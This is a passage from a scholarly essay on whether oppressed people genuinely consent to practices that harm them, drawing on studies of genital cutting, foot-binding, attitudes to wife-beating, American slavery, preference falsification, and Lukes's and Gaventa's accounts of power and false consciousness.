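Mackie also cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students. Of the 70 women, 60 per cent wanted to abolish genital cutting, yet 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least 26 per cent gave both answers. It is hard to explain those women's answers by saying they had come to approve of the custom. One village in northern Sudan had moved from infibulation to a milder form of cutting. Some infibulated women there remained single while their younger sisters and cousins, who had undergone the milder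 form, had married. Women in the village seem to have had better marriage prospects if they had undergone whichever form was usual at the time.

False beliefs and low standards also matter in Mackie's account. Some Bambara people in Mali believe that contact with the clitoris during sex can kill a man, and few couples would risk testing this. Infibulated women in Sudan told an interviewer that they urinated normally, but when asked how long it took, they gave answers such as 15 minutes. Nearly every woman they knew had undergone the same operation, so they had nothing to compare their experience with. A convention can begin without such beliefs and later make them very hard to correct.

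In 1998 Mackie learned that villages in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had come up with the pledge independently. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on the convention model.

### Neighbours who made different choices in Sudan

If the model is right, nearly all or nearly none of the families in any group that marries among itself will cut their daughters. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might tell an official what they thought he wanted to hear, so the researchers didn't want to rely on their answers. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The researchers photographed the feet of girls starting primary school, and doctors asked the girls during a routine examination whether they had been "purified", the local word for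 cutting. The study collected usable data on about 2,300 girls.

In one community the estimated rate was 100 per cent. The other 44 lay in between, spread smoothly with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that didn't. Families who cut often lived next door to families who did not.

The researchers tested whether each village contained two groups of families with opposite norms about cutting, each marrying only among themselves. They measured how quickly 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with good and bad words. Two such groups should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single cluster centred close to neutral.

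This is strong evidence against the simple model in Gezira, because families that refused to cut evidently had neighbours who also refused. Marriage prospects may still matter, since some of the adults surveyed in every community said their family would refuse a marriage over the other family's cutting practices. The game in the table also assumes that all families have the same payoffs. If some families would cut whatever others did, and some would never cut, a stable mixture is possible even if the remaining families care a great deal about marriage. The communities could also have been partway through abandoning the custom, but if the change were as quick as in Tinghsien, it would be surprising to find nearly all of them in transition at the same time.

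The findings also matter for public pledges to stop cutting. The University of Zurich quotes Sonja Vogt's warning that such pledges may have little effect on families with private reasons for cutting. They might simply bring together those who were already inclined to stop. A parent who cuts her daughter because she thinks her religion requires it, or that it makes a girl properly feminine, has a reason to continue even if her neighbours stop.

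### Foot-binding and girls' work

The convention account of foot-binding has a rival too. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates argue from interviews with 1,800 elderly women that village families bound girls' feet to make them sit still and work. The girls spun, wove and did other handwork, and many households depended on selling what they made. Gates reached a similar conclusion from interviews with almost 5,000 women in Sichuan. On this view, the custom ended when cheap factory goods made the girls' work unprofitable. According to Harvard Gazette's *Unraveling a brutal custom* (2011), the researchers reject both the claim that bound feet helped women marry well and the claim that campaigns ended the practice.

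Some evidence favours them. Mackie reports that Gates found footbinding was more common where women's work could be done sitting down, and that hardly any of her interviewees remembered hearing propaganda against it. The pledge societies may have mattered mostly to educated people in cities.

But rejecting the marriage explanation altogether seems too strong. One woman whom Bossen and Gates quote was seven when her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, telling her that they were too big and that no family would want her. When they got home, her mother made her sit down and spin. Families could easily have had both motives, and Gates herself, according to Mackie, found that they discussed the trade-off between a good marriage and the need for heavy labour. The interviewees were also recalling early childhood, so they could describe their work better than their parents' reasons.

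If labour was the main reason for foot-binding, the bargain differed from the one Mackie describes. In his account, the mother harms her daughter for the daughter's own future, whereas in the labour account the household profits from the harm immediately. Bossen, in a remark on Santa Rosa Junior College's *China and Foot-binding*, said that women who bound their daughters' feet had their own interest in controlling girls' labour. In both accounts, mothers accepted the custom on behalf of seven-year-old daughters who had not agreed to it, and calling it a bargain that women accepted hides this.

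### Private opinions and public ones

People may not tell an interviewer whether they support a custom or follow it reluctantly. A list experiment estimates how many support it without revealing which people do. Researchers read half the participants a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half hear the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as one supporting genital cutting. If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, the difference of 0.4 implies that about 40 per cent of people support cutting.

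Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting in South Central Ethiopia*, used lists to question 1,620 adults indirectly. Few people openly supported cutting, but their responses to the lists suggested much more support. People who had been to school were among those hiding it. De Cao and Lutz (2018), in *Sensitive Survey Questions*, also found hidden support in Ethiopia, but among women without schooling and women targeted by a campaign against cutting.

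These results suggest that people who conceal their views on cutting may be hiding support for it rather than opposition. Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, and an interviewer probably looks like someone who disapproves of it. The results also count against the view that nearly everyone who cuts secretly wants to stop. But the list method can't show why someone supports cutting. A mother who counts the statement because an uncut daughter would stay single is still bargaining, accepting the custom so that her daughter can marry.

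For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and asked them in private whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 per cent said yes, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed.

The economists then told a random half of the men the true figure. All the men chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. About 32 per cent of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. A few months later, 16 per cent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The difference in how many wives had such jobs was small and could have been due to chance.

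The men's problem resembled the one Mackie describes, except that the penalty they feared was not real. Each thought he would face disapproval for something that most of his neighbours accepted, so correcting the mistake was enough to change what some of them did, without a pledge. The experiment provides much less evidence about women's acceptance of the restriction, because the economists questioned only husbands.

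### Women who say that wife-beating is justified

In surveys on domestic violence, many women appear to accept their own subordination. Interviewers in many poorer countries ask whether a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife in certain situations, such as when she argues with him or neglects the children. In India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 45 per cent of women and 44 per cent of men said yes for at least one of seven situations. The figure for women had been 52 per cent four years earlier. *Attitudes towards domestic violence in 49 low- and middle-income countries* (Sardinha and Nájera Catalán, 2018) found that women were more likely than men to justify beating in 36 of the 49 countries.

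Across Indian states, the figures range from about 15 per cent of women in Himachal Pradesh to 84 per cent in Telangana. They don't follow other measures of how women fare. In Kerala, which had by far the best ratio of women to men in Sen's comparison, about half of women gave a justification.

A woman who answers "yes" may think husbands have a right to hit their wives, or she may be reporting the local rules. Schuler and Islam (2008), in *Women's Acceptance of Intimate Partner Violence Within Marriage in Rural Bangladesh*, examined what women meant by their answers and concluded that standard survey questions can pick up what women think their community accepts instead of their own opinions. In a survey experiment in rural Uganda, Tsai, Kakuhikire and colleagues (2017) found that people were less willing to justify a beating if they were told that the wife had broken a rule by accident.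 The usual question leaves out whether she meant to break it, so two women may give different answers only because they assume different circumstances.

Some women may also benefit from the rule. The reason that Indian women accepted most often was disrespect towards in-laws. A woman who has obeyed her mother-in-law for years, and who expects obedience from her son's wife, could approve of punishing disrespect without thinking that she deserves to be hit. This would fit Kandiyoti's account. If this explanation is right, women should become more likely to accept this reason in particular once they have a daughter-in-law. Women may also say they approve because they fear a relative who is listening, or approve because they learned early to expect little, as Vasanti did.

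The surveys would be more informative if interviewers asked separately what the woman thinks, what she believes her neighbours think, and what she would want her daughter to do if the daughter's husband hit her. A woman who calls beating justified but would tell her daughter to come home is describing a rule she puts up with. One who would send her daughter back may believe in the rule, or may know that the family can't afford to support her.

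## Contentment as pretence: slavery in the American South

Slaveholders in the American South had much more power to punish an honest complaint than the husbands and in-laws discussed in the previous section, and they were unusually confident that the people they owned were content. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian defender of slavery, claimed in *Cannibals All!* (1857) that slaves were "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world." Anyone who believed this had to explain why so many slaves ran away. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright suggested in a New Orleans medical journal that runaways had a mental illness, which he called drapetomania.

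The claim outlived slavery. In an essay on the stereotype of the docile slave, Nuruddin describes how a 1918 book by the white southerner Ulrich B. Phillips dominated historical writing on American slavery until the 1950s. Phillips thought that Black people were by race "submissive rather than defiant" and that slavery had been fairly mild.

Douglass explained the praise that slaves gave their masters with a story about Colonel Lloyd, who owned so many people that he didn't recognise them. Lloyd met a man on the road, asked whom he belonged to, and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man said no, the colonel worked him too hard. Lloyd rode on without saying who he was. Two or three weeks later, an overseer told the man that he was being sold to a Georgia slave trader for finding fault with his master. He was taken away in chains at once and never saw his family again.

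Slaveholders also sent spies to find out what their slaves thought, so it was dangerous to be honest even with someone who clearly wasn't the master. Looking unhappy was risky too, because a master could whip a slave for a dissatisfied expression. Douglass said he had sung to drown his sorrow and hardly ever because he was happy, though visitors often took slaves' singing as a sign of happiness.

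Some of the praise was not meant for white listeners. When Colonel Lloyd's slaves met those of a neighbour, Jacob Jepson, they argued about who had the better master. Lloyd's slaves boasted that Lloyd could buy Jepson, and Jepson's replied that Jepson could whip Lloyd. These arguments usually ended in a fight. Yet the same people who defended their masters in these comparisons cursed them at other times. They seemed to feel that a master's importance passed to his slaves, and they thought it a disgrace to belong to a poor man. Like the poor Hindus whom Ambedkar described, they got some standing from having other people to look down on. Fear can't explain this praise, but the praise doesn't show that they were content to be slaves.

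### How masters tried to produce real contentment

Douglass thought slaveholders also tried to make slaves truly content. "To make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one," he wrote. His own wish for freedom grew stronger whenever his life improved. He planned his first escape while working for William Freeland, the best master he ever had. Later he worked in a Baltimore shipyard where about seventy-five men could give him orders, and he was too harried to think much about liberty. He began to think about it again when he had a trade and some free time. If other slaves were like him, the worst-treated might have complained least, which is what Sen feared about deprived people in general.

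Douglass thought masters used the holidays between Christmas and New Year to manage discontent. They liked their slaves to spend the week drinking, and some placed bets on who could drink the most whisky. Slaves who knew little of freedom took this for a sample of it. By the end of the week they felt sick, and many concluded that there was little to choose between liberty and slavery. Some masters treated smaller wants the same way, forcing a slave who had stolen molasses to eat it until he was ill.

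This differs from sour grapes, in which people talk themselves out of wanting something. Here, masters gave slaves a bad sample of freedom. But Douglass also called the holidays "safety-valves" and predicted an immediate insurrection if masters abolished them. That prediction, which he had no way to test, implies that most slaves were still angry underneath.

Douglass saw how badly masters could misjudge what slaves wanted. At Freeland's farm, more than forty people came to a secret Sunday school to learn to read, each risking thirty-nine lashes. Their masters thought they spent the day wrestling and drinking. When someone betrayed Douglass's plan for a group escape, Freeland's mother brought biscuits for two of the plotters, Henry and John Harris, and screamed at Douglass that they would never have thought of running away without him. She may have been partly right, since Douglass said he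 had set out to fill their minds with thoughts of freedom. But he also found them ready to act once there was a workable plan, and Henry refused to let the constables tie him even at gunpoint.

### Elkins and the closed system

In *Slavery* (1959), the historian Stanley Elkins argued that the docile slave of southern folklore had really existed. Elkins described this figure, whom slaveholders demeaningly called Sambo, as loyal but lazy, prone to lying and petty theft, and attached to his master as a child is to a parent. In 1956, the historian Kenneth Stampp had rejected Phillips's racial theory and argued that slavery was brutal and that slaves widely resisted it. Elkins agreed that slavery was brutal, but he thought the brutality had produced the submissive behaviour that Phillips attributed to race.

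Elkins started from the law, claiming that no institution in the United States effectively limited what a master could do to a slave. He called this a closed system, in which the slave depended on one man for food, permission, punishment and reward, and no other authority could help him. Kneebone (1975), in *Sambo and the Slave Narratives*, quotes Elkins's conclusion that this produced "the dependency not of the developing child but of the perpetual child."

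Elkins had little direct evidence about slaves' personalities, so he drew an analogy with Nazi concentration camps. He used the accounts of survivors, including the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, who had been a prisoner at Dachau and Buchenwald. They reported that prisoners who were cut off from their earlier lives and completely in the guards' power often became childish, and that some long-term prisoners copied the guards' manners and values. These prisoners were adults with settled personalities, and they changed within a few years. Elkins reasoned that if total power could do this to them, it could do the same to captives from Africa and to children who grew up under it.

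He did not think it happened to everyone. House servants, craftsmen in towns, slaves who hired out their own time, foremen, and families on small farms escaped the full pressure of the system. His typical Sambo was a field hand on a large plantation.

Elkins's thesis goes further than internalized oppression as defined earlier. A person can believe that her group is inferior and still make plans, hold grudges and think for herself, but he described damage to the whole personality.

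### Replies to Elkins

An obvious weakness is that one of Elkins's main sources for his description of Sambo was the testimony of slaveholders, as a 1980 review in the Virginia Quarterly Review points out. Slaves had more reason to put on an act for slaveholders than for anyone else, and a master could not easily tell whether a man was childlike or pretending to be.

John Blassingame, in *The Slave Community* (1972, revised 1979), also objected to the analogy. The camps existed largely to kill people, while plantations existed to exploit them, and an owner who wanted decades of work from slaves usually let them have families and some hours to themselves. In the quarters, away from the master, they had parents, spouses and preachers whose opinions also mattered to them, so the system was less closed than Elkins supposed.

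Blassingame thought slaves had many kinds of personality, and he described three. Sambo existed but was in a minority. Nat, whose name recalls Nat Turner, the leader of an 1831 revolt, was the rebel and frequent runaway. Jack, the most common type, was partly a bargainer, who worked faithfully as long as the demands on him were reasonable, and partly a pretender, who deferred to his master in order to survive but did not identify with him. Blassingame found his Sambos mostly among house servants, one of the groups that Elkins had exempted, so they were not quite arguing about the same people.

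Eugene Genovese gave masters' ideas a larger role. In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), he argued that masters and slaves shared an ethic of paternalism, in which the master owed care and the slave owed labour. Slaves could use this ethic against their master. If he had always given them Sundays off or a garden plot, they treated it as a right and resented losing it. But the ethic also made it harder to reject slavery altogether, because complaining that a master had failed in his duties meant accepting that he had them. Mill had made a similar observation about wives, who complained about cruel husbands long before they complained about marriage law.

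Later historians doubted that there had been much of a bargain. An essay in The New York Review of Books, from about 2000, describes the work of two of them. Michael Tadman's research on the slave trade showed that buying and selling people was central to the system, and Norrece Jones argued that masters kept control mainly by threatening to break up families. Slaves with strong family ties were the easiest to threaten. A mother who obeyed for fear of losing her children was acting under coercion, so her obedience was hardly part of a bargain.

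The same essay discusses a study of runaways by John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger, who estimated conservatively that more than 50,000 slaves ran away each year, between 1 and 2 per cent of the enslaved population. Most stayed near the plantation and were eventually caught. Some negotiated from hiding and came back only when the master promised better conditions or no whipping, which does look like a bargain. Few runaways reached the North, so the small percentage is not evidence that the rest were content.

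#### Why published narratives cannot settle it

Many of Elkins's critics relied on autobiographies by former slaves. Kneebone examined thirty-six of these, which supplied 72 per cent of the evidence that Blassingame took from such sources, and found that the writers had led unusual lives. All but two grew up in the North or the border states, where large plantations were less common. Sixteen had been house servants, and thirteen had spent an important part of their lives in towns, where only about 13 per cent of slaves lived. Only one, Peter Randolph, had worked as a field hand the whole time he was enslaved, and his neighbours thought his master too lenient.

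Elkins had said that people like these would escape the worst effects, so their independence of mind doesn't refute him. But his exemptions cover nearly everyone who was in a position to write a book, which protects his thesis from this kind of evidence without supporting it.

Kneebone also caught historians trimming quotations. Douglass had written about a song whose singers did not "expect to stay much longer here". To him and five companions, the line meant escaping to a free state, but to some others it meant dying and going to heaven. Blassingame left out the others when he quoted Douglass, which made the coded meaning seem general.

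The narratives do contain evidence that slavery affected how enslaved people thought. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), Douglass wrote that slaves learned from the cradle to see their masters as superior and almost sacred, and that few outgrew the feeling. Henry Box Brown believed as a child that his master was God and his master's son was Jesus. James Pennington escaped at twenty-one and became a clergyman, but said it took him two years to free his mind and four to lose his cringing manner.

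Douglass described something like this happening to him at sixteen, under Edward Covey, a farmer with a reputation for breaking slaves. After six months of Covey's treatment, he had only a "few expiring embers of freedom" left. Then he fought Covey for nearly two hours, and his confidence came back. Pennington's slow recovery and Douglass's rapid one count against the idea of the slave as a perpetual child, but they also make it hard to believe that submission was always just an act.

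### Interviews with former slaves

The Federal Writers' Project, a government programme, interviewed over 2,300 former slaves between 1936 and 1938, and many remembered their masters fondly. According to the Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans who taught a community college course in North Carolina in the 1990s used the interviews to claim that 70 per cent of slaves had been satisfied with their lives.

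But white interviewers conducted about 1,900 of the interviews, and some of them came from families that had once owned slaves. The people they questioned were old, mostly very poor, and living under segregation. Some thought the interviewer might get them government help. Martin Jackson, one of the former slaves interviewed, said that many old slaves "closes the door before they tell the truth" about slavery, and that with the door open they talked about how kind their masters had been.

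Some of the interviewers were Black, so historians can check how much the interviewer's race affected the answers. In *Slavery Remembered* (1979), Paul Escott classified the answers by hand and found that 72 per cent of those who spoke to white interviewers called their food under slavery good, compared with 46 per cent of those who spoke to Black interviewers. Twenty-six per cent expressed an unfavourable view of their former master to a white interviewer, compared with 39 per cent to a Black one. If the two groups of former slaves had been treated alike, and those who spoke to Black interviewers were frank, then white interviewers missed about a third of the people who held an unfavourable view.

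Berreman noticed a similar change in the Himalayas when he replaced his Brahmin interpreter. Escott's figures have the advantage of coming from a large number of interviews. They also limit how much pretence can explain, because most people didn't express an unfavourable view of their master even to a Black interviewer. Some may have said nothing either way, and others were still wary, but a few probably meant their praise.

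For an undergraduate statistics thesis, *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*, Kambhampati (2018) used a computer to count words in 1,463 of the interviews. Forms of the word "whip" appeared 1.15 times per interview with a Black interviewer and 0.41 times with a white one. Former slaves also talked more to Black interviewers about beatings, slave patrols and the Ku Klux Klan.

These differences are smaller than they look. Kambhampati writes that the counts allow for the length of each interview, but they seem to be raw averages, since the figure for "rape" works out at exactly one mention in the 286 interviews by Black interviewers. Those interviews were on average 38 per cent longer. After a rough correction for length, whipping still comes up about twice as often in them, but "beat" and "hurt" come up only about a fifth more often.

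Kambhampati also looked at Arkansas separately, because the share of Black interviewers varied greatly between states and the differences might have been regional. The pattern there was similar, though the figure for whipping must be wrong, since it implies more mentions to Black interviewers in Arkansas alone than in all the states together. An attempt to measure how warmly people spoke of their masters found no significant difference, probably because it relied on a general list of positive and negative words that suited these interviews badly. For example, the list counted "free" as a negative word.

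Both analyses rely on poor evidence. The interviews took place more than seventy years after emancipation, and only 16 per cent of the people interviewed had reached twenty-one by 1865. The project interviewed fewer than 2 per cent of surviving former slaves, mostly those who lived near its offices, and some editors cut passages that went against white ideas about race. Nobody assigned interviewers at random, so Black interviewers may have met people with worse memories of slavery. This is somewhat less likely to explain the whole gap, because the sociologist Herman Lantz found that the interviewer's race did not affect what people reported about family relationships, a safer subject than a master's cruelty.

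The interviews are good evidence that Black southerners in the 1930s hid what they thought from white people. They are less direct evidence about the 1850s, though a slave risked much more by answering honestly than a pensioner did.

### What people did when slavery ended

The Civil War removed the constraint. In May 1861, weeks after the fighting began, three enslaved men whom the Confederates had put to work on fortifications escaped to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia, and its commander refused to send them back. Historians estimate that several hundred thousand enslaved people had reached Union lines by the end of the war. More than 186,000 Black men served in the Union army, and over three-quarters of them had been slaves. Not all were eager, and one recruiter complained of having to coax them, but service on this scale would be very surprising if enslaved people had been perpetual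 children.

The historian Leon Litwack collected accounts of these years in *Been in the Storm So Long* (1979), the subject of the Virginia Quarterly Review essay. Slaveholders were astonished at who left. One Virginian lamented that the slaves who had seemed most devoted "were the first to leave us", and a Tennessee woman complained that hers had gone without saying goodbye. Former slaves agreed that the best treated often left first, which fits what Douglass said about his own desires. Elkins could reply that favoured slaves tended to be house servants, whom he had exempted, but it is harder to say this of the roughly 140,000 soldiers.

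Freed people also searched for relatives whom their owners had sold. Some walked long distances to the last place they had heard a relative was, and for decades people placed newspaper notices naming lost parents and children. The *Southwestern Christian Advocate*, a Methodist paper in New Orleans, ran a regular column of these notices called "Lost Friends". These searches are hard to reconcile with Elkins's claim that a slave's attachment to his master was the key to his whole character.

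Many freed people stayed where they were, some because they had nowhere else to go and others because they felt that their ruined former owners needed them. One man who had left wrote to his former master that he was sorry to have gone. Another, saying goodbye a month after the Confederate surrender, promised to protect his old master from anyone who troubled him and told him to call for Sambo if he needed anything. Then he corrected himself and said his name was now Mr Samuel. He seems to have been sincerely fond of the man but determined not to be his slave any longer.

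There was also no mass uprising, even while many white men were away at war. One Black man later regretted this and said, "We couldn't help stick to our masters." Others were waiting to see who would win. A man from Harnett County, North Carolina, remembered celebrating emancipation about a dozen times. Each time Union soldiers passed through, they announced that the slaves were free. Then somebody else ordered everyone back to work, and they went, so an observer who arrived between celebrations would have taken them for willing workers.

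The Review's essay points out that Litwack worked by piling up examples, and that for each person who left, one can usually find another who stayed. So we can't learn from his book what proportion had been pretending. That so many left so quickly is evidence against deeply adapted desires, which should have taken time to revive. But it doesn't distinguish pretence from bargained compliance, because in either case people would leave promptly once they had somewhere safe to go.

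### The hidden transcript

James C. Scott developed the distinction between public and hidden transcripts, introduced earlier, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook whom Mary Livermore, a governess from New England, had known as quiet and deferential. Aggy's master beat her daughter in front of her, apparently for a theft the girl had not committed. Aggy kept silent until he left the room, then passionately described to Livermore the day when God would take revenge on white people.

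The speech seems too well developed to have been a sudden outburst. Scott thought people work out such ideas together, in places where their superiors can't hear them. In the South these included the slave quarters and secret religious meetings in the woods. Besides talk, a hidden transcript includes actions such as stealing food, working slowly, or running a Sunday school like Douglass's. Masters have one too, because they say things among themselves that they would not say in front of their slaves.

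Scott also wrote about messages that people deliver in public but in disguise. Slaves told folk tales in which a weak, clever rabbit outwits stronger animals, and sang hymns about the Israelites' escape from Egypt. A master could hear these and find nothing to punish. The disguise also makes the messages hard for historians to interpret. The song about not staying much longer could express a plan to escape for one singer and a hope of heaven for another.

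Private talk is not always more honest than public talk, either. People in the quarters had to live with one another, and someone who admired the master might have kept quiet about it. The quarrels between Lloyd's slaves and Jepson's show that slaves sometimes praised their masters among themselves, too. Scott used his evidence to argue that subordinates rarely believe the ideas that justify their position, a larger claim that the next section takes up.

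### How apparent consent can collapse

Douglass describes how an overseer, Austin Gore, shot a slave named Demby for refusing to come out of a creek to be whipped. Gore told his employers that if one slave refused correction and lived, the others would copy him, and the slaves would end up free. He evidently believed that the slaves' obedience depended on what they saw others get away with, not on contentment.

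The economist Timur Kuran turned this idea into a theory, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his model, each person has a private opinion of the regime and decides whether to oppose it openly. Opposing it alone is dangerous, but the danger falls as more people join in. Most people also dislike hiding their opinions. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before she will join them.

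The table adapts one of Kuran's examples. Two villages have ten people each, and their thresholds are the same except for one person's.

| Person | Threshold in the first village | Threshold in the second village |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first village, person 1 protests regardless of what anyone else does. Nobody will join a single protester, so a visitor finds one troublemaker and nine people who seem satisfied. In the second village, person 2 needs only one other protester, so she joins person 1. Two protesters are enough for person 3 to join, three are enough for person 4, and so on until nine people are protesting. Person 10 never joins, because even nine protesters are not enough for that person.

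Yet the first nine people in both villages may hate the regime equally. Person 2 in the second village might be slightly braver, or might have quarrelled with an official that morning. Such a small change can turn near-unanimous support into near-unanimous opposition, and since people conceal their thresholds, neither the rulers nor the protesters can predict the shift. Kuran used the model to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which had looked secure, fell so quickly in 1989.

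It also suggests why Gore killed Demby in front of the other slaves, and why Covey never sent Douglass to the public whipping post for fighting him. Douglass guessed that Covey wanted to protect his reputation as a slave-breaker. If so, Covey let one rebel go unpunished to keep other slaves from hearing that a boy of sixteen had beaten him.

The Union army made it safer for each person to leave, whether or not her neighbours did, so emancipation was mostly not a cascade like the one in the second village. Where the soldiers moved on, people went back to pretending. The model is also much better at explaining a collapse afterwards than at predicting one. Researchers can estimate hidden opinions with list experiments, but they find it far harder to measure how many others each person would need to see protesting before joining in, and almost any sequence of events will fit some set of these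 thresholds.

Kuran pointed out that people still falsify their preferences after a regime falls, because those who sincerely supported it now have a reason to say they always hated it. Some former slaves who criticised their masters to Black interviewers may have been adjusting to their listeners in this way, so the true share with unfavourable views could be somewhat below Escott's 39 per cent as well as above it.

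Kuran also argued that pretence can turn into belief. If everyone is afraid to criticise an arrangement, children grow up without hearing the case against it, and some come to accept what their parents only pretended to accept. He thought this had helped to preserve caste in India. The danger was probably smaller in the slave quarters, where a child could hear her mother praise the master in the yard and curse him at home. It would be much greater where parents were afraid to speak freely even to their own children.

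## Whether false consciousness explains obedience

Children who sincerely accept what their parents only pretended to accept would be a case of false consciousness, the name for beliefs that misrepresent people's own position or interests and help keep a social order in place. Many Marxists, and later some feminists and psychologists, have thought that such beliefs explain why people obey rulers they greatly outnumber. The reasoning usually goes roughly like this:

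1. The social order harms the people at the bottom, who would do better under a different one.
2. There are enough of them to change it if they acted together.
3. They don't try.
4. People who understand their interests, and can advance them, do so.
5. So the people at the bottom must misunderstand their interests.

Many versions add that people hold the mistaken beliefs because those beliefs protect the order.

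The argument treats inaction as evidence of distorted belief, so anyone can apply it without asking the people concerned what they think. Yet many of the people in earlier sections went along with a social order without being mistaken about it. The Sri Lankan women who hid their earnings in several places, for example, understood their husbands very well. Anyone who explains obedience by false consciousness has to show that distorted beliefs account for something that fear, poverty and a lack of allies don't.

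### From Engels to Lukes

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, used the phrase more narrowly in *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of July 1893. He wrote that a thinker produces ideology consciously but "with a false consciousness", because he doesn't know what really drives his thinking. Engels had historians and philosophers in mind, not workers. A historian may believe that Adam Smith defeated earlier economists simply by reasoning better, and so overlook the economic changes that Smith's ideas reflected. Engels joked that if free trade had only required the right idea, Richard the Lionheart could have introduced it instead of going on crusade, and spared everyone five hundred years of misery.

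McCarney, in *Ideology and False Consciousness*, notes that Marx himself never used the phrase and that the slogan goes back to this one remark. McCarney also denies that Marx thought of ideology as a kind of error. Leiter (2025), in *How Are Ideologies False?*, thinks Marx did. On Leiter's reading, an ideological belief is false in that it goes against the interests of the people who accept it. They may be wrong about what is good for them in itself, or about how to get it. A worker who wants higher wages but opposes the union that would win them makes the second kind of mistake. That kind is much easier to demonstrate, since an economist can check whether unions raise wages without telling the worker what to want.

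In 1923 the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács applied the idea of false consciousness to the outlook of whole classes. The best-known modern version is in Lukes's *Power*, first published in 1974. It draws partly on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's concept of hegemony, or rule through ideas that the ruled take for common sense.

Steven Lukes was responding to American political scientists who studied power by watching decisions. Robert Dahl examined redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, found that different people got their way on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also stop an issue from coming to a decision. They described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders deflected Black residents' demands by making appointments and setting up task forces. Lukes accepted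 that prevailing in decisions and keeping issues from being decided were both forms of power, and he added a third dimension. The powerful may prevent people from having grievances at all, by shaping what they perceive and want so that they "accept their role in the existing order of things".

Lukes argued that assuming people without grievances must agree with the existing order rules out manipulated agreement by definition. That is correct, but assuming that they have been manipulated would be just as arbitrary. Lukes defined power as affecting someone in a way contrary to her interests, so he needed a way to identify her interests that doesn't depend on what she now says she wants. He proposed that her real interests are what she would choose if she could choose independently of the other party's power, for example by taking part in democratic politics. He insisted that she, and not the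 people with power over her, has to identify them.

Researchers can't usually observe that choice, so they have to look for the closest substitute. Lukes emphasized a study by Matthew Crenson of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, while Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to do anything, because its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. People in Gary presumably liked clean air as much as people in East Chicago did, so they probably hadn't consented to the smoke. But they may have kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, which wouldn't require any distorted belief.

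### A quiet valley in Appalachia

John Gaventa, a student of Lukes, made the most detailed attempt to find the third dimension of power in a real place. In *Power and Powerlessness*, first published in 1980, Gaventa (1982) studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area that crosses the Kentucky-Tennessee border. A British company controlled much of the land and minerals, and most residents were poor. Gaventa had expected them to rebel and wanted to know why they didn't.

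Gaventa thought the owners had used Lukes's three kinds of power one after another. They won open conflicts because they had more money, jobs and influence. They then used what they had won to keep questions about their land and taxes out of local politics. After enough defeats, people stopped trying, and some came to accept the situation or even defend it. Their inaction saved the owners the effort of fighting them and left the owners stronger for any future conflict. *Beyond the prepositions* (Gaventa, 2020) summarises the last stage as instilling a sense of powerlessness and acceptance. But feeling powerless is different from accepting the situation. A miner who feels powerless after losing every strike may simply have learned from experience, and need not think the company deserves to win.

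Gaventa saw that he couldn't infer distorted beliefs from quiet alone. Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of anonymous study notes on the first chapter of Gaventa's book, lists the checks he proposed. A researcher should find out from history whether people came to agree with the order by choice or after someone defeated them. The researcher should also look at what they do when the powerful are temporarily weak or when outsiders offer help, compare them with equally poor people who live under different conditions, and try to trace how the owners' ideas reached the residents. If the researcher finds no sign that power produced the quiet, he should conclude that the agreement is genuine. The argument set out at the start of this section has no such rule, so under it any quiet population would count as deceived.

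The valley's history is evidence against the view that residents genuinely agreed to their situation. Miners in the region fought hard for a union in the early 1930s and lost to evictions, arrests and armed guards. Later events also suggest that many residents had never consented, since people who had seemed content began to act once they had information and allies. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (2018), Gaventa described two large community organisations, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky, that had fought destructive mining and unequal taxes for about forty years. Both grew out of research into who owned the land, which activists used to mobilise residents.

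This is good evidence that the quiet was not consent, but it is weaker evidence of false consciousness. Residents who had not known how much land the companies held lacked a fact, like the women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't know they were malnourished. Others may have known and been waiting for people to act with them. Gaventa's discussion of the miners' union raises a similar problem. Many local miners kept supporting the union's national president, Tony Boyle, when Joseph Yablonski ran against him in 1969. Killers acting on Boyle's orders then murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter. Miners might have supported Boyle out of gratitude, because they believed he was on their side, or because they sensibly wished not to be seen opposing him.

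Gaventa has partly conceded that he underestimated resistance. He wrote in 2020 that when he returned to the valley, he was impressed by dozens of examples of organising that he had not observed in his earlier research or that had begun since. If the resistance was already there during that research, the quiet he set out to explain was partly an illusion, whereas if it was new, the quiet was real and later ended.

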